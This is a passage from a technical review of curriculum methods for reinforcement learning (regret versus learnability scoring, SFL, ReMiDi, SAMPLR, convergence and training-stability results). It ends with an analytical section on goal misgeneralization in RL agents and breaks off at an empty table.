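| By p(1−p) | 84% | 76% |
| By p alone (easy tasks) | 50% | 11% |
| By 1−p alone (hard tasks) | 1% | 1% |
| Equally | 36% | 64% |
| PLR | 69% | 70% |

Weighting by 1−p is the same as weighting by regret if every task is solvable, as the researchers assumed. This weighting failed completely, presumably because the student kept getting tasks on which it never earned a reward. The result against PLR is less impressive than it looks, because measuring p took 16 million extra steps in one task and 33 million in the other. A version that replaced p with the critic's prediction needed no extra steps and reached 71% in both tasks, about the same as PLR, though it was ahead of PLR early in training.

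### Do the usual estimates track regret?

The main evidence against the regret estimates comes from Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot uses laser range readings to cross an 11-by-11-meter map full of obstacles. They took an agent trained by PLR with MaxMC, one of the two regret estimates described earlier, and collected 2,500 random levels, 250 from each tenth of the range of success rates. They ran the agent on these levels again and compared the scores.

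MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. On solvable levels, true regret falls as the success rate rises, so MaxMC tended to be higher where regret was lower. Positive value loss, the other estimate, had a weak correlation with learnability but was so noisy that many solved levels also got high scores. The researchers suspect that the critic can't estimate the value of a position well because the robot sees so little of the map.

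This analysis used one trained agent in one environment, and the correlation with success was weak. The levels that each method stored during training are better evidence. Rutherford and colleagues measured these over three runs per method.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
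| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% | 95% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 69% | 99% |
| Levels chosen by learnability | 0.22 | 59% | 61% |

PLR and ACCEL stored levels that were hardly more learnable than random ones. Their higher mean success rates aren't enough to show that the methods favor easy levels, because random levels include impossible ones, which both regret estimates are supposed to filter out. But the success rates do limit how high the regret could be. If success scores 1, the average regret was at most 0.16 for PLR's stored levels and 0.06 for ACCEL's. The student had solved each level chosen by learnability at least once, so these levels were solvable, and their average regret was about 0.41. In this experiment, learnability was better than the regret estimates at identifying high-regret levels, which is what those estimates were designed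 to do.

### Sampling for learnability

Rutherford and colleagues turned the score into a training method, sampling for learnability (SFL). With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels and run the current student on each for 2,000 steps, without training it.
2. Calculate the student's success rate p on each level, and from it p(1−p).
3. Store the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability, replacing the previous set.
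4. Train the student for 50 updates. Each update uses 256 levels, half of them drawn evenly from the stored set and half of them new random levels.
5. Go back to step 1.

The best settings for SFL varied by environment. In JaxNav, SFL stored just 100 levels and trained only on those. In the mazes, it screened 25,000 levels every 100 updates.

SFL needs no antagonist, and its scores don't depend on a critic, but it needs many more simulator steps. With the settings above, it took about 1.5 screening steps for each training step in JaxNav and 7.6 in the mazes. This was practical because Rutherford and colleagues' simulators run thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor, and screening involves no learning. In the mazes, each round of screening took 2.2 seconds and the training that followed took 35 seconds. On a slow simulator or a real robot, screening would take up most of the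 time.

The estimate of p is also rough. If the student gets eight attempts at a level it solves one time in ten, there is a 43% chance that it fails all eight and the level scores zero.

### Results on the worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues tested each agent on the levels where it did worst, rather than on a few hand-designed levels. They ran the agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels. They then reran it on the α% of levels with the lowest success rates and reported the average success rate from the new runs. They used new runs because the agent does badly on some levels in the first runs only by chance. Statisticians call this kind of measure the conditional value at risk.

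In single-agent JaxNav, all of the methods had similar average success over the 10,000 levels, but SFL did better than domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL on the worst ones. In standard mazes with 60 walls, SFL again led on the worst levels, while most methods scored about the same on hand-designed mazes. SFL also led with four robots sharing a map, and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules and goals change from task to task. (ACCEL doesn't apply there because the tasks come from a fixed database.)

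These comparisons were mostly fair to the older methods. The researchers used 60 runs to tune SFL, 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL. In single-agent JaxNav, they gave SFL fewer updates to make up for its screening time. But with several robots, they matched the number of updates, and a run took about 25 hours with SFL and 18 with ACCEL.

The test provides limited evidence of robustness because its levels come from the same random generator that supplies SFL's training levels. At the rate calculated earlier for 50-wall mazes, 10,000 mazes would contain about one open five-tile corridor and almost certainly no ten-tile one. The hand-designed mazes contain such structures, and SFL had no clear lead on them.

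Two further experiments help to explain SFL's advantage. In the first, a teacher in single-agent JaxNav scored levels by 1−p and chose only from those known to be solvable, which made the score close to true regret. It did as well as SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones. Without the solvability check, it did poorly because it favored impossible levels. Choosing levels by regret therefore worked well in JaxNav, and the poor results came from inaccurate estimates of regret.

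This seems to contradict the 1% success rates in the gate and grid-pattern tasks. Differences in how the tasks give rewards probably explain this. JaxNav gives the robot small rewards for moving toward the goal, so it can learn something on levels it never finishes. The other two tasks give no reward until the agent succeeds.

In the second experiment, Rutherford and colleagues changed how the score depends on p, but still gave zero to levels the student always or never solves. Scoring all the other levels equally did worse than p(1−p), but still beat the regret-based methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of SFL's advantage therefore comes from leaving out levels the student always or never solves. A score close to 1−p matched p(1−p) in JaxNav but did worse in XLand-Minigrid.

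### What learnability gives up

Learnability has no equivalent of the theorem by Dennis and colleagues, which guarantees, under certain conditions, that the student succeeds wherever success is possible. Suppose a student solves every maze without a locked door and fails every maze with one. Learnability is then zero on every maze, so a teacher that maximizes it would not favor mazes with locked doors. The student's regret on those mazes is 1, so a teacher that maximizes true regret would choose only them.

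However, those mazes wouldn't teach the student anything if it had no chance of succeeding and was rewarded only for success. The difference matters most when success is very rare but possible. If p is 0.001, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and a regret-based teacher would keep providing attempts. SFL, with eight attempts per level, would miss the level more than 99% of the time. It relies on the skills the student learns on other levels to raise p until the level passes screening.

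In the tasks where p(1−p) applies, true regret can be calculated for some levels without the optimal policy, so defenders of learnability are only partly right that it is out of reach. If a level is deterministic and ends in success or failure, one success proves that it is solvable, and its regret is then 1−p. For levels that have never been solved, regret is unknown because they may be unsolvable.

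*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* builds a method on this asymmetry. The method records every condition under which the agent has ever stayed safe, and trains a classifier to estimate which conditions are feasible. It then trains the agent more on conditions it has not yet handled and on those it once handled but now fails. On difficult starting conditions in simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies stayed safe in over 50% more cases than those of the best earlier method. This suggests that never-solved levels can be worth training on, at least where staying safe is the only aim.

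Choosing levels by true regret can also work poorly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that a regret-maximizing teacher can get stuck on levels where the student's regret can't fall any further.

### Better estimates of regret

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* proposes a different regret estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA). Positive value loss rises when the student plays better than expected, which is less likely on a hard level. MNA is instead based on promising positions that the student failed to use. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a level. Halfway through, the student reaches a position from which the critic predicts 0.8, then gets lost. In a deterministic level, a policy could repeat the first half and then continue as the student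 normally does, which would earn 0.8 on average. If the critic's predictions are right, regret is at least 0.5.

MNA beat both older estimates in standard mazes, whether PLR or ACCEL used it. The gap was larger in mazes where some goals lay behind a locked door. PLR did very badly there with either older estimate, and SFL also did poorly, but PLR with MNA was the best of the existing methods. The paper suggests that the final outcome of an episode contains too little information when a few levels are much harder than the rest. But MNA also relies on the critic, which may overrate an impossible level, so the method gives a score of zero to any level the student has never solved. Like learnability, it therefore overlooks levels that are solvable but that the student hasn't solved yet.

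*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) keeps positive value loss and adds two terms. One is the error of a network that predicts what the student will observe next. The other, co-learnability, measures how much the estimated difficulty of the replayed levels falls after the student trains on a given level. The average success rates on 12 unfamiliar mazes, with ten runs per method, were as follows.

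| Method | 10,000 updates | 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 23% | 41% |
| Robust PLR | 45% | 65% |
| ACCEL | 54% | 60% |
| TRACED | 66% | not reported |

TRACED learned about as much as robust PLR in half the updates. Most of the gain came from the prediction error. In a separate comparison, the full method reached 70%, compared with 65% without co-learnability and 40% without the prediction error. The prediction error may work by rewarding novelty. It probably doesn't make the score a better estimate of regret, because an unfamiliar level can be hard to predict even if the student plays it perfectly. With several robots in JaxNav, TRACED beat robust PLR and did about as well as SFL, though this test used three runs and a fifth of the original training.

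Positive value loss can also work if another rule removes mastered levels. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses it to choose among levels arranged from easier to harder, but moves on from a level as soon as the student's average return passes a threshold. Liu and Chen report better robustness than PLR and ACCEL in mazes and on the two-legged walker's courses. The threshold addresses the problem in Rutherford and colleagues' table, where most stored levels were already solved.

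*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of regret and learnability. Its teacher adjusts the probability of each stored level by gradient ascent, with a bonus for spreading probability across levels. The paper proves that, with true regret and a fixed set of levels, training finds a policy that small changes can't noticeably improve. This is weaker than finding the minimax-regret policy, but earlier methods had no convergence guarantee. The proof doesn't cover learnability, because a teacher that maximizes p(1−p) is not directly opposed to the student.

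They could calculate true regret in the mazes, where it gave by far the best results on the worst solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid they had to estimate regret with positive value loss, and their method beat earlier ones only when it used learnability instead. So true regret seems to be the better score for worst-case performance when it can be calculated, and learnability seems better when the only available estimate of regret is poor.

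Monette and colleagues also extended learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes. They multiplied the standard deviation of a level's returns by a bell curve centered on the average return across levels, which lowers the scores of levels with returns far from that average. They added the bell curve because returns sometimes varied a lot on levels where the agent did very badly. With this score, both their method and SFL beat the best earlier PLR result in Craftax, a complex survival game.

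In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) use learnability in the same game to choose which levels a language model modifies and which the agent replays. Their mean return was 17% above the strongest baseline, but the system differs from the baselines in many other ways. They also found that a low success rate can be misleading. The agent often collected easy rewards and ignored a level's goal, which made the level look too hard. A large bonus for reaching the goal fixed this.

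### Measuring progress directly

Learnability predicts how much a student will improve on a level from how often it succeeds now. Learning progress instead measures how much its performance has recently changed. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* gives a standard form,

LP<sub>i</sub>(θ) = |R<sub>i</sub>(θ) − R<sub>i−1</sub>(θ)|,

where R<sub>i</sub>(θ) is the student's return on level θ at stage i.

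In that paper (2026), the teacher then picks each level with probability proportional to exp(LP<sub>i</sub>(θ)/β), so a smaller β concentrates training on the levels with the most change. The formula takes the absolute value, so a level also scores highly if the student is getting worse at it. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) notes that this is part of the usual definition.

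If a coin flip decides a level, the student's success rate stays at one-half, so learnability is at its maximum, while learning progress is correctly zero apart from noise. With ten attempts at each stage and a success rate near one-half, however, the measured change has a standard deviation of about 0.22, enough to hide a real improvement of 0.1. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) reduces this noise by fitting a straight line to as many as seven recent success rates and using its slope. This requires the student to return to the same task many times, whereas SFL keeps drawing new levels.

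*PACE* needs no history because it measures how far a single training update on a level moves the student's network weights. If the update follows the gradient of expected return, the student's improvement is roughly proportional to the square of that distance. But a real update follows a noisy estimate of that gradient, so a level whose outcome depends on luck can move the weights without improving the student.

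Learning progress has not clearly outperformed the other scores. ALP-GMM, which uses it, trailed ACCEL on most of the two-legged walker's courses. Learning progress also shares learnability's main weakness, since a level the student has never solved shows no change in success rate and so scores zero.

### What would settle the dispute

Mazes are the best test because a program can find the shortest path and so calculate the true regret. Researchers could test true regret, MNA, learnability and learning progress separately in the same selection algorithm, giving each the same total number of simulator steps, including those used for screening. They would need to run the comparison both with rewards only for success and with small rewards along the way, because the difference in rewards probably explains why choosing levels by 1−p worked in JaxNav and failed elsewhere. The test mazes should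 include long corridors and other structures that random generators rarely produce.

The most informative measurement would be the number of solvable but previously unsolved mazes that the student learns to solve under each score. If that number is clearly higher under true regret, then ignoring levels with p near zero limits what the student learns, and better ways to recognize solvable levels would be worth the computation. If the numbers are about equal, skills learned on levels the student solves about half the time are carrying over to harder ones, and using learnability sacrifices little in practice.

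## What the minimax-regret guarantee leaves out

A teacher could measure regret perfectly and still produce a student that fails most mazes. The minimax-regret rule limits only the student's largest regret. If that largest regret comes from levels on which the student can't improve, any performance on the other levels satisfies the rule as long as its regret is no higher. The rule also doesn't depend on how often each level occurs, and its guarantee holds only at an equilibrium, which training may never reach.

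### Two mazes that look the same

Beukman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pair of T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end of the bar in one maze and at the right end in the other, but the student can't see it, so the two mazes look identical. Going to the correct end pays +1 and going to the wrong end pays −1. A student that goes left with probability q has an expected return of 2q − 1 when the goal is on the left and 1 − 2q when it is on the right. The best possible return in either maze is 1, so the student's regrets are

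2(1 − q) and 2q.

These always add up to 2, so the larger one is at least 1. It equals 1 only if the student picks an end at random.

Suppose the level space also contains ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Regret on these mazes can't exceed 0.9. A student that picks randomly in the T-mazes has a maximum regret of 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze or stands still in all of them, so both are minimax-regret policies.

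A perfect regret-maximizing adversary would never show the student an ordinary maze, even at the start of training, because one of the T-mazes always has a regret of at least 1. At equilibrium, it picks each T-maze half the time. The student can't learn anything from this mixture, since going left and going right both return 0 on average. Each T-maze is solvable on its own, unlike a maze with a sealed goal, but no single policy can solve both.

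Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation, and the regret that no available policy can remove is irreducible regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives an identity that separates it from the rest. For a distribution Λ over levels, the average regret of a policy π equals

[max<sub>π′</sub> V(π′, Λ) − V(π, Λ)] + min<sub>π′</sub> regret(π′, Λ),

where V(π, Λ) is the policy's average return and regret(π′, Λ) is the average regret of π′. Training can reduce only the part in brackets. For an equal mix of the two T-mazes, that part is 0 for any student that goes to one of the ends, and the irreducible part is 1.

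The size of the irreducible regret determines when stagnation begins. If the T-maze rewards were +0.4 and −0.4, the adversary would pick ordinary mazes until the student's regret on all of them fell to 0.4. The usual maze reward for a solution of M steps is 1 − 0.9M/T, with T = 250, so failing a maze that needs 167 steps gives a regret just below 0.4. The student could therefore end training unable to solve any maze that needs 167 or more steps.

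All of this is consistent with the theorem of Dennis and colleagues, which assumes that a single policy can succeed wherever success is possible. Scoring levels by learnability doesn't avoid the problem either. The student succeeds in half of its attempts at a T-maze, so sampling for learnability could fill the method's stored set of levels with T-mazes, though the random levels that the method mixes in by default would still include ordinary mazes.

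### Minimax regret, one group of levels at a time

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter rule, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It starts from an ordinary minimax-regret policy and improves it in rounds:

1. Find an equilibrium between the student and a regret-maximizing adversary, and note which levels the adversary uses.
2. Remove those levels from the adversary's choices. Freeze the student's behavior after every sequence of observations and actions that could occur when it plays them.
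3. Find a new equilibrium on the remaining levels, changing the student's behavior only where it is not frozen.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

In the example, the first round produces a student that picks randomly in the T-mazes. Ordinary mazes look different from T-mazes, so the student is free to learn them in the next round.

The original bound still holds after every round, because the largest regret over the whole level space never rises. The student behaves exactly as before on the removed levels, so its regret there can't change. On the remaining levels, it could always keep its old policy, so the new equilibrium can't give it a higher worst-case regret.

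Recomputing the minimax-regret choice at every point in an episode, measuring regret from there onward, is a more obvious approach than freezing behavior, but it fails. Beukman and colleagues show why with an example in which the agent bets $100 on which of two levels it is in. Before betting, the agent sees a clue that is right 99% of the time. An agent that follows the clue wins $98 on average in either level, compared with $100 for one that knows the level, so its worst-case regret is $2.

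After the clue appears, however, both levels are still possible, and minimax regret doesn't account for how likely each one is. Betting on either level risks a regret of $200, so the minimax-regret choice is to flip a coin, which has an expected regret of $100. An agent that flipped a coin at this point would raise its worst-case regret over the whole game from $2 to $100.

The refinement avoids this reversal, but it minimizes worst-case regret on the remaining levels only among policies that keep the frozen behavior. If an ordinary maze begins exactly like a T-maze, the student therefore has to keep picking randomly at the start, even if a different choice would be better in the ordinary maze.

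### ReMiDi

Beukman and colleagues turned the rule into an algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions). It runs robust PLR with one buffer of levels for a fixed time, then starts another buffer. Before storing a new level, it plays the student's actions on the levels in earlier buffers and compares the observations. If the whole episode matches one from an earlier level, ReMiDi rejects the new level. If only the beginning matches, it trains the student on the part that differs. In the maze experiments, it used four buffers of 256 levels each.

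The researchers tested ReMiDi on tasks they had designed to have high irreducible regret. In one, the agent pulls one of 64 levers. On some levels it sees which lever is correct, and the reward is +1 for a correct pull and −1 for a wrong one. On the others it has to guess, and the rewards are +10 and −10. Guessing at random returns −9.7 on average, which leaves an irreducible regret of 19.7, while regret on the visible levels can't exceed 2. Robust PLR, given the true regret, trained almost entirely on the guessing levels. Both methods' agents solved about one in 64 of those levels, the best possible by guessing. On the visible levels, ReMiDi's agent was always right, but robust PLR's agent had not learned to pull the lever it was shown.

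They ran a similar test on simulated robots. Some levels were ordinary walking tasks with disturbed actions. Others ended after the robot made a single guess at a hidden correct action, gaining or losing 10,000 points. The table gives average returns over ten runs for walking without disturbances. The minimax-return method is robust PLR with levels scored by low return instead of high regret.

| Robot | Robust PLR | Minimax return | ReMiDi |
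|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

When half of the generated levels were T-mazes, which have irreducible regret, Robust PLR trained almost entirely on them, and its agents did poorly on standard test mazes. In another version, half of the levels blinded the agent by setting its observations to zero. Robust PLR again preferred the levels with irreducible regret, but its agents still solved many test mazes, so training on such levels isn't always worthless. ReMiDi did better in both versions.

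These experiments show that stagnation can happen, but not how often it happens in tasks not designed to cause it. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that inaccurate regret estimates make the adversary less consistent in choosing the levels with the highest regret. Such inaccuracy would not help much with the T-mazes. If the critic correctly predicts an average return of 0, a T-maze that the student has solved once gets a MaxMC score of 1, and its positive value loss averages 0.5. An ordinary maze that the student has never solved, and expects to fail, scores 0 on both.

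ReMiDi also has to check whether an episode could have come from an earlier level. The researchers could do this exactly because their environments were deterministic. In a stochastic environment, the algorithm would need a learned model of which episodes are likely. The full method could require as many rounds as there are levels, so in practice it runs a few rounds of fixed length. If a round ends before the student reaches a minimax-regret policy, the next round stops training the student on behavior that still needs improvement. Because all rounds use the same neural network, training on new levels can also change behavior that should stay fixed.

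### When a curriculum distorts the odds

In the T-mazes, nobody knows how often the goal is on the left. If the designer knew it was there 90% of the time, the student should go left. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) studies cases like this, where part of a level is hidden from the student but the designer knows how often each possibility occurs.

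After a sequence of observations and actions τ, the value of a policy is an average over the levels the student might be in:

V(π | τ) = Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ | τ) V(π | τ, θ), where P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) P(τ | θ).

A curriculum changes P(θ), the frequency of each level in training. This does no harm if the trajectory τ reveals the level, because the sum over possible levels then has only one term. If τ leaves something important about the level hidden, the change in frequency can make a different action look best. Jiang and colleagues call this curriculum-induced covariate shift.

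The main example is a choice between fruits. The agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors, and eats an apple or a banana in the last one. The apple is correct with probability 0.7 and gives a reward of 3. Otherwise the banana is correct and gives a reward of 10. The wrong fruit gives no reward, and the agent can't see which fruit is correct. Always eating the apple gives an average reward of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, while always eating the banana gives 0.3 × 10 = 3. The apple is the better choice only if it is correct more than 10/13 of the time, or about 77%.

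Minimax regret gives a different answer. If the agent eats the banana with probability b, its regret is 3b on apple levels and 10(1 − b) on banana levels. Its maximum regret is lowest when the two are equal, at b = 10/13. That policy earns 2.79 on average, slightly less than the best possible 3. But if the apple were correct 95% of the time, the same policy would earn 1.04, while always eating the apple would earn 2.85.

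Training can go worse than expected from the equilibrium. While the student prefers bananas, it has regret only on apple levels, so the curriculum supplies more of them. Once more than 77% of the levels are apple levels, the student learns to prefer apples, and the curriculum switches to bananas. In the experiment, the share of apple levels swung widely under robust PLR. After 200 million steps, robust PLR had the lowest return of the methods compared, below even domain randomization, which leveled off at about 1.0.

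The simple remedy is to let the curriculum choose the rooms but draw the correct fruit at its true rate. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. With it, agents solved levels with more rooms and always chose the banana when they reached the end.

The example shows that minimax regret can waste knowledge a designer has. It is not an objection to using the rule when the frequencies are unknown, because the designer then has no true rate to draw from.

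### SAMPLR

Naive grounding works well in the fruit example because the hidden variable matters only at the end. If rare hidden conditions matter throughout the episode, the student may need extra practice with them. Jiang and colleagues use the example of black ice. A driver who seldom meets ice will handle it badly, but one who trains constantly on icy roads may drive too slowly on dry ones.

Their method, Sample-Matched PLR or SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose the hidden conditions but corrects what the student learns from them. At each step of a replayed level, it does the following:

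1. It calculates how likely each hidden condition is, given the true frequencies and what has happened so far in the episode.
2. It copies the current state into a second simulator and redraws the hidden conditions there from these probabilities.
3. It runs the student's action in the second simulator and trains the student on the resulting reward and next state.
4. It continues the episode in the original level.

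The student encounters the situations that the curriculum favors, such as a skid into a sharp bend, but learns to expect ice ahead only as often as it really occurs.

In the driving test, each track had its own ice rate, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of about 6%. After a car has passed n tiles, k of them icy, the expected rate for the rest of the track is (1 + k)/(16 + n). If the curriculum picks a track where 5 of the first 20 tiles are icy, SAMPLR trains the student as if about 17% of the tiles ahead were icy, instead of 25%.

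After 5 million training steps, the researchers tested the agents on Formula One circuits. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

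SAMPLR matched naive grounding under realistic conditions and did clearly better at 40% and 60% ice. All the methods failed at the highest ice rates, where even SAMPLR scored below zero.

Robust PLR had the lowest average in every row because it exposed drivers to less ice than random sampling did, not because it made them too cautious. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dry tracks allow higher returns, and so more regret, than icy ones. It can therefore be hard to predict whether a curriculum will make a condition such as ice more or less common in training.

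At equilibrium, SAMPLR has a stronger guarantee than training on the true distribution, which makes the student nearly optimal only on average. SAMPLR makes the student nearly optimal in the situations that arise on each level, including rare ones, as judged by the true distribution. The argument is that the curriculum trains the student where its shortfall is largest, so if the shortfall is small there, it is small everywhere.

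To use SAMPLR, the designer must know the true frequencies and be able to reset the simulator to any state. The driving experiment used an exact copy of the simulator and exact probabilities, so it doesn't show how well a learned model would work. Beukman and colleagues also object that SAMPLR assumes the curriculum gives some probability to every level that really occurs, but in their T-maze example, a perfect adversary gives none to ordinary mazes.

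### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* still makes the guarantee conditional on reaching a Nash equilibrium. The T-mazes show why training may not reach one. Let x be the student's probability of going left minus 1/2, and y the adversary's probability of picking the left-goal maze minus 1/2. The student's average regret is then

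1 − 4xy.

The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. Suppose the student lowers this quantity and the adversary raises it, each by gradient steps of size η:

x → x + 4ηy and y → y − 4ηx.

The student moves toward whichever maze is more common, and the adversary moves toward the maze the student gets wrong. Each step multiplies x² + y², their squared distance from the equilibrium, by 1 + 16η². Unless the players start at the equilibrium, they spiral away from it until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

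The bonus that Monette and colleagues give the adversary for spreading its probability across levels addresses this problem. Their objective is

min<sub>x</sub> max<sub>y</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>(x) + αH(y),

where x now stands for the student's network weights, y<sub>i</sub> is the probability of level i, and s<sub>i</sub>(x) is the student's regret there. H(y) = −Σ y<sub>i</sub> ln y<sub>i</sub> is the entropy, which is highest when all levels are equally likely, and α sets how much it counts. In the T-maze game, the entropy term pulls the adversary back toward equal probabilities. Near the equilibrium, the players then spiral inward, as long as α is below 2 and η is below α/4.

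For neural networks, the convergence proof shows only that the student passes through some approximately stationary policy during training. At that policy, the gradient of the objective is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε, even when the adversary responds as well as it can. The proof requires a fixed, finite set of levels, bounded rewards and episodes, and a smooth policy that gives every action some minimum probability. The adversary must also give every level some minimum probability and learn much faster than the student. The bound on the number of updates includes a term proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε can require 16 times as many updates.

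A stationary policy may still perform badly. A student that almost never finds the goal gets almost no gradient, so it can meet the stationarity condition without having learned anything. The theorem also covers only the best policy reached during a run, which may not be the last one.

The entropy term changes the target as well. If the adversary can choose any distribution, its best response gives each level a weight proportional to exp(s<sub>i</sub>/α), and the student ends up minimizing

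α ln Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(s<sub>i</sub>/α).

With N levels, the smoothed maximum of regret is at least the largest regret and exceeds it by at most α ln N, where α controls the amount of smoothing. In their maze experiments with true regret, Monette and colleagues used 4,000 levels and α = 0.032, so the gap could be as large as 0.27, where regret runs from 0 to about 1. A smaller α would narrow the gap but raise the bound on the number of updates.

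The entropy term also makes stagnation less severe. With α = 0.032, an ordinary maze with a regret of 0.9 gets about 4% of the weight of a T-maze with a regret of 1, whereas an adversary without the entropy term would give it none. But a maze with a regret of 0.5 gets less than a millionth of the T-maze's weight, so the student would still stop improving well before it had mastered ordinary mazes.

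The experiments provide only indirect support for the theory. The practical version replaced levels during training and used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with an adaptive optimizer, none of which the proof covers. Monette and colleagues made these changes because the theoretical version performed worse. In XLand-Minigrid, where the method's improvement was largest, they also set α to zero, which removed the term the proof depends on.

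The maze experiments are closer to the theory, since they used true regret with the entropy term. Monette and colleagues report that PLR performed no better with true regret than with MaxMC. The method's advantage in mazes therefore probably depends on how it turns regret into training levels, as well as on using true regret.

### When the student stops being able to learn

Convergence proofs assume that the student continues to optimize effectively. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*. They used Kinetix, a collection of two-dimensional physics tasks in which an agent controls motors and thrusters on randomly generated objects. Its large levels contain up to 16 shapes and six joints, compared with seven shapes and one joint in its small levels.

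Over 2 billion steps of PLR, the student's network weights kept growing. On large levels, the critic got worse at ranking situations by the returns that followed, and the network's representations of different situations became more alike. PLR's regret estimates for these levels stayed high even though the student's success rate and the levels' learnability were low.

This looks like regret stagnation, but Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest instead that the student may have become worse at learning from levels that are still useful. Their evidence that PLR kept prioritizing unproductive levels is limited because they infer priority from positive value loss, whereas PLR ranks levels by MaxMC in the settings they list.

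The stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed the student but not the teacher's rule. The researchers limited the size of the critic's weights after every update and trained the critic to predict probabilities over 51 ranges of return instead of a single number. Together, these changes improved success rates and returns under PLR, ACCEL and sampling for learnability, with the same number of environment steps. On large levels, limiting the weights accounted for most of the gain. When training on small levels was extended to 5 billion steps, the ordinary student's return fell after the first 2 billion, while the stabilized student's kept rising.

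Domain randomization benefited too, so the problem can occur without an adaptive curriculum. If an adaptive teacher's scores depend on the critic, though, a deteriorating critic can also make the teacher choose worse levels. The results cover one environment and one learning algorithm, and they don't establish which of the observed changes in the network caused the poor performance.

Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, trace some plateaus to a different cause. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in most of these experiments, estimates each update from a limited sample of episodes. If the policy changes too much in response to a noisy sample, it keeps moving around a good solution without settling. In Kinetix, performance under standard settings stopped improving within 10 billion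 steps. With more than a million environments running in parallel, it kept rising for a trillion steps.

They also took agents that had stopped improving on a simulated walking task with 512 different robot bodies, and limited how much each update could change the policy. The agents started improving again immediately, so neither the tasks nor the networks had reached their limit. The same test would help with a student that has stalled under a regret-based teacher. If the student improves on the same levels after someone reduces its update size or stabilizes its critic, at least some of its remaining regret was reducible.

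## Whether regret-based training fixes the agent's goal

A student can solve every maze it trains on and still learn the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner of the maze. The mouse could learn to go to the cheese or to the corner, and both rules earn the same reward on most training levels. If the cheese is then placed elsewhere, a mouse that learned to go to the corner still navigates there skillfully but ignores the cheese.

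Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations of this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish it from a failure to generalize abilities, as when an agent gets stuck in an unfamiliar maze. An agent that misgeneralizes its goal still crosses the maze expertly, but to the wrong place. They argue that this second failure may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skill to bring about very bad outcomes.

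Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so more often reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level, and the resulting agent still collected coins anywhere.

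An agent's "goal" here is a description of its behavior, and a network can learn more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. The agent went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

### What average return permits and minimax regret forbids

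In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyze whether the choice of training levels can prevent this failure. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than C. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

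Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. The table compares two mice at α = 0.01, ignoring the small reduction in return from a longer route.

| Policy | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
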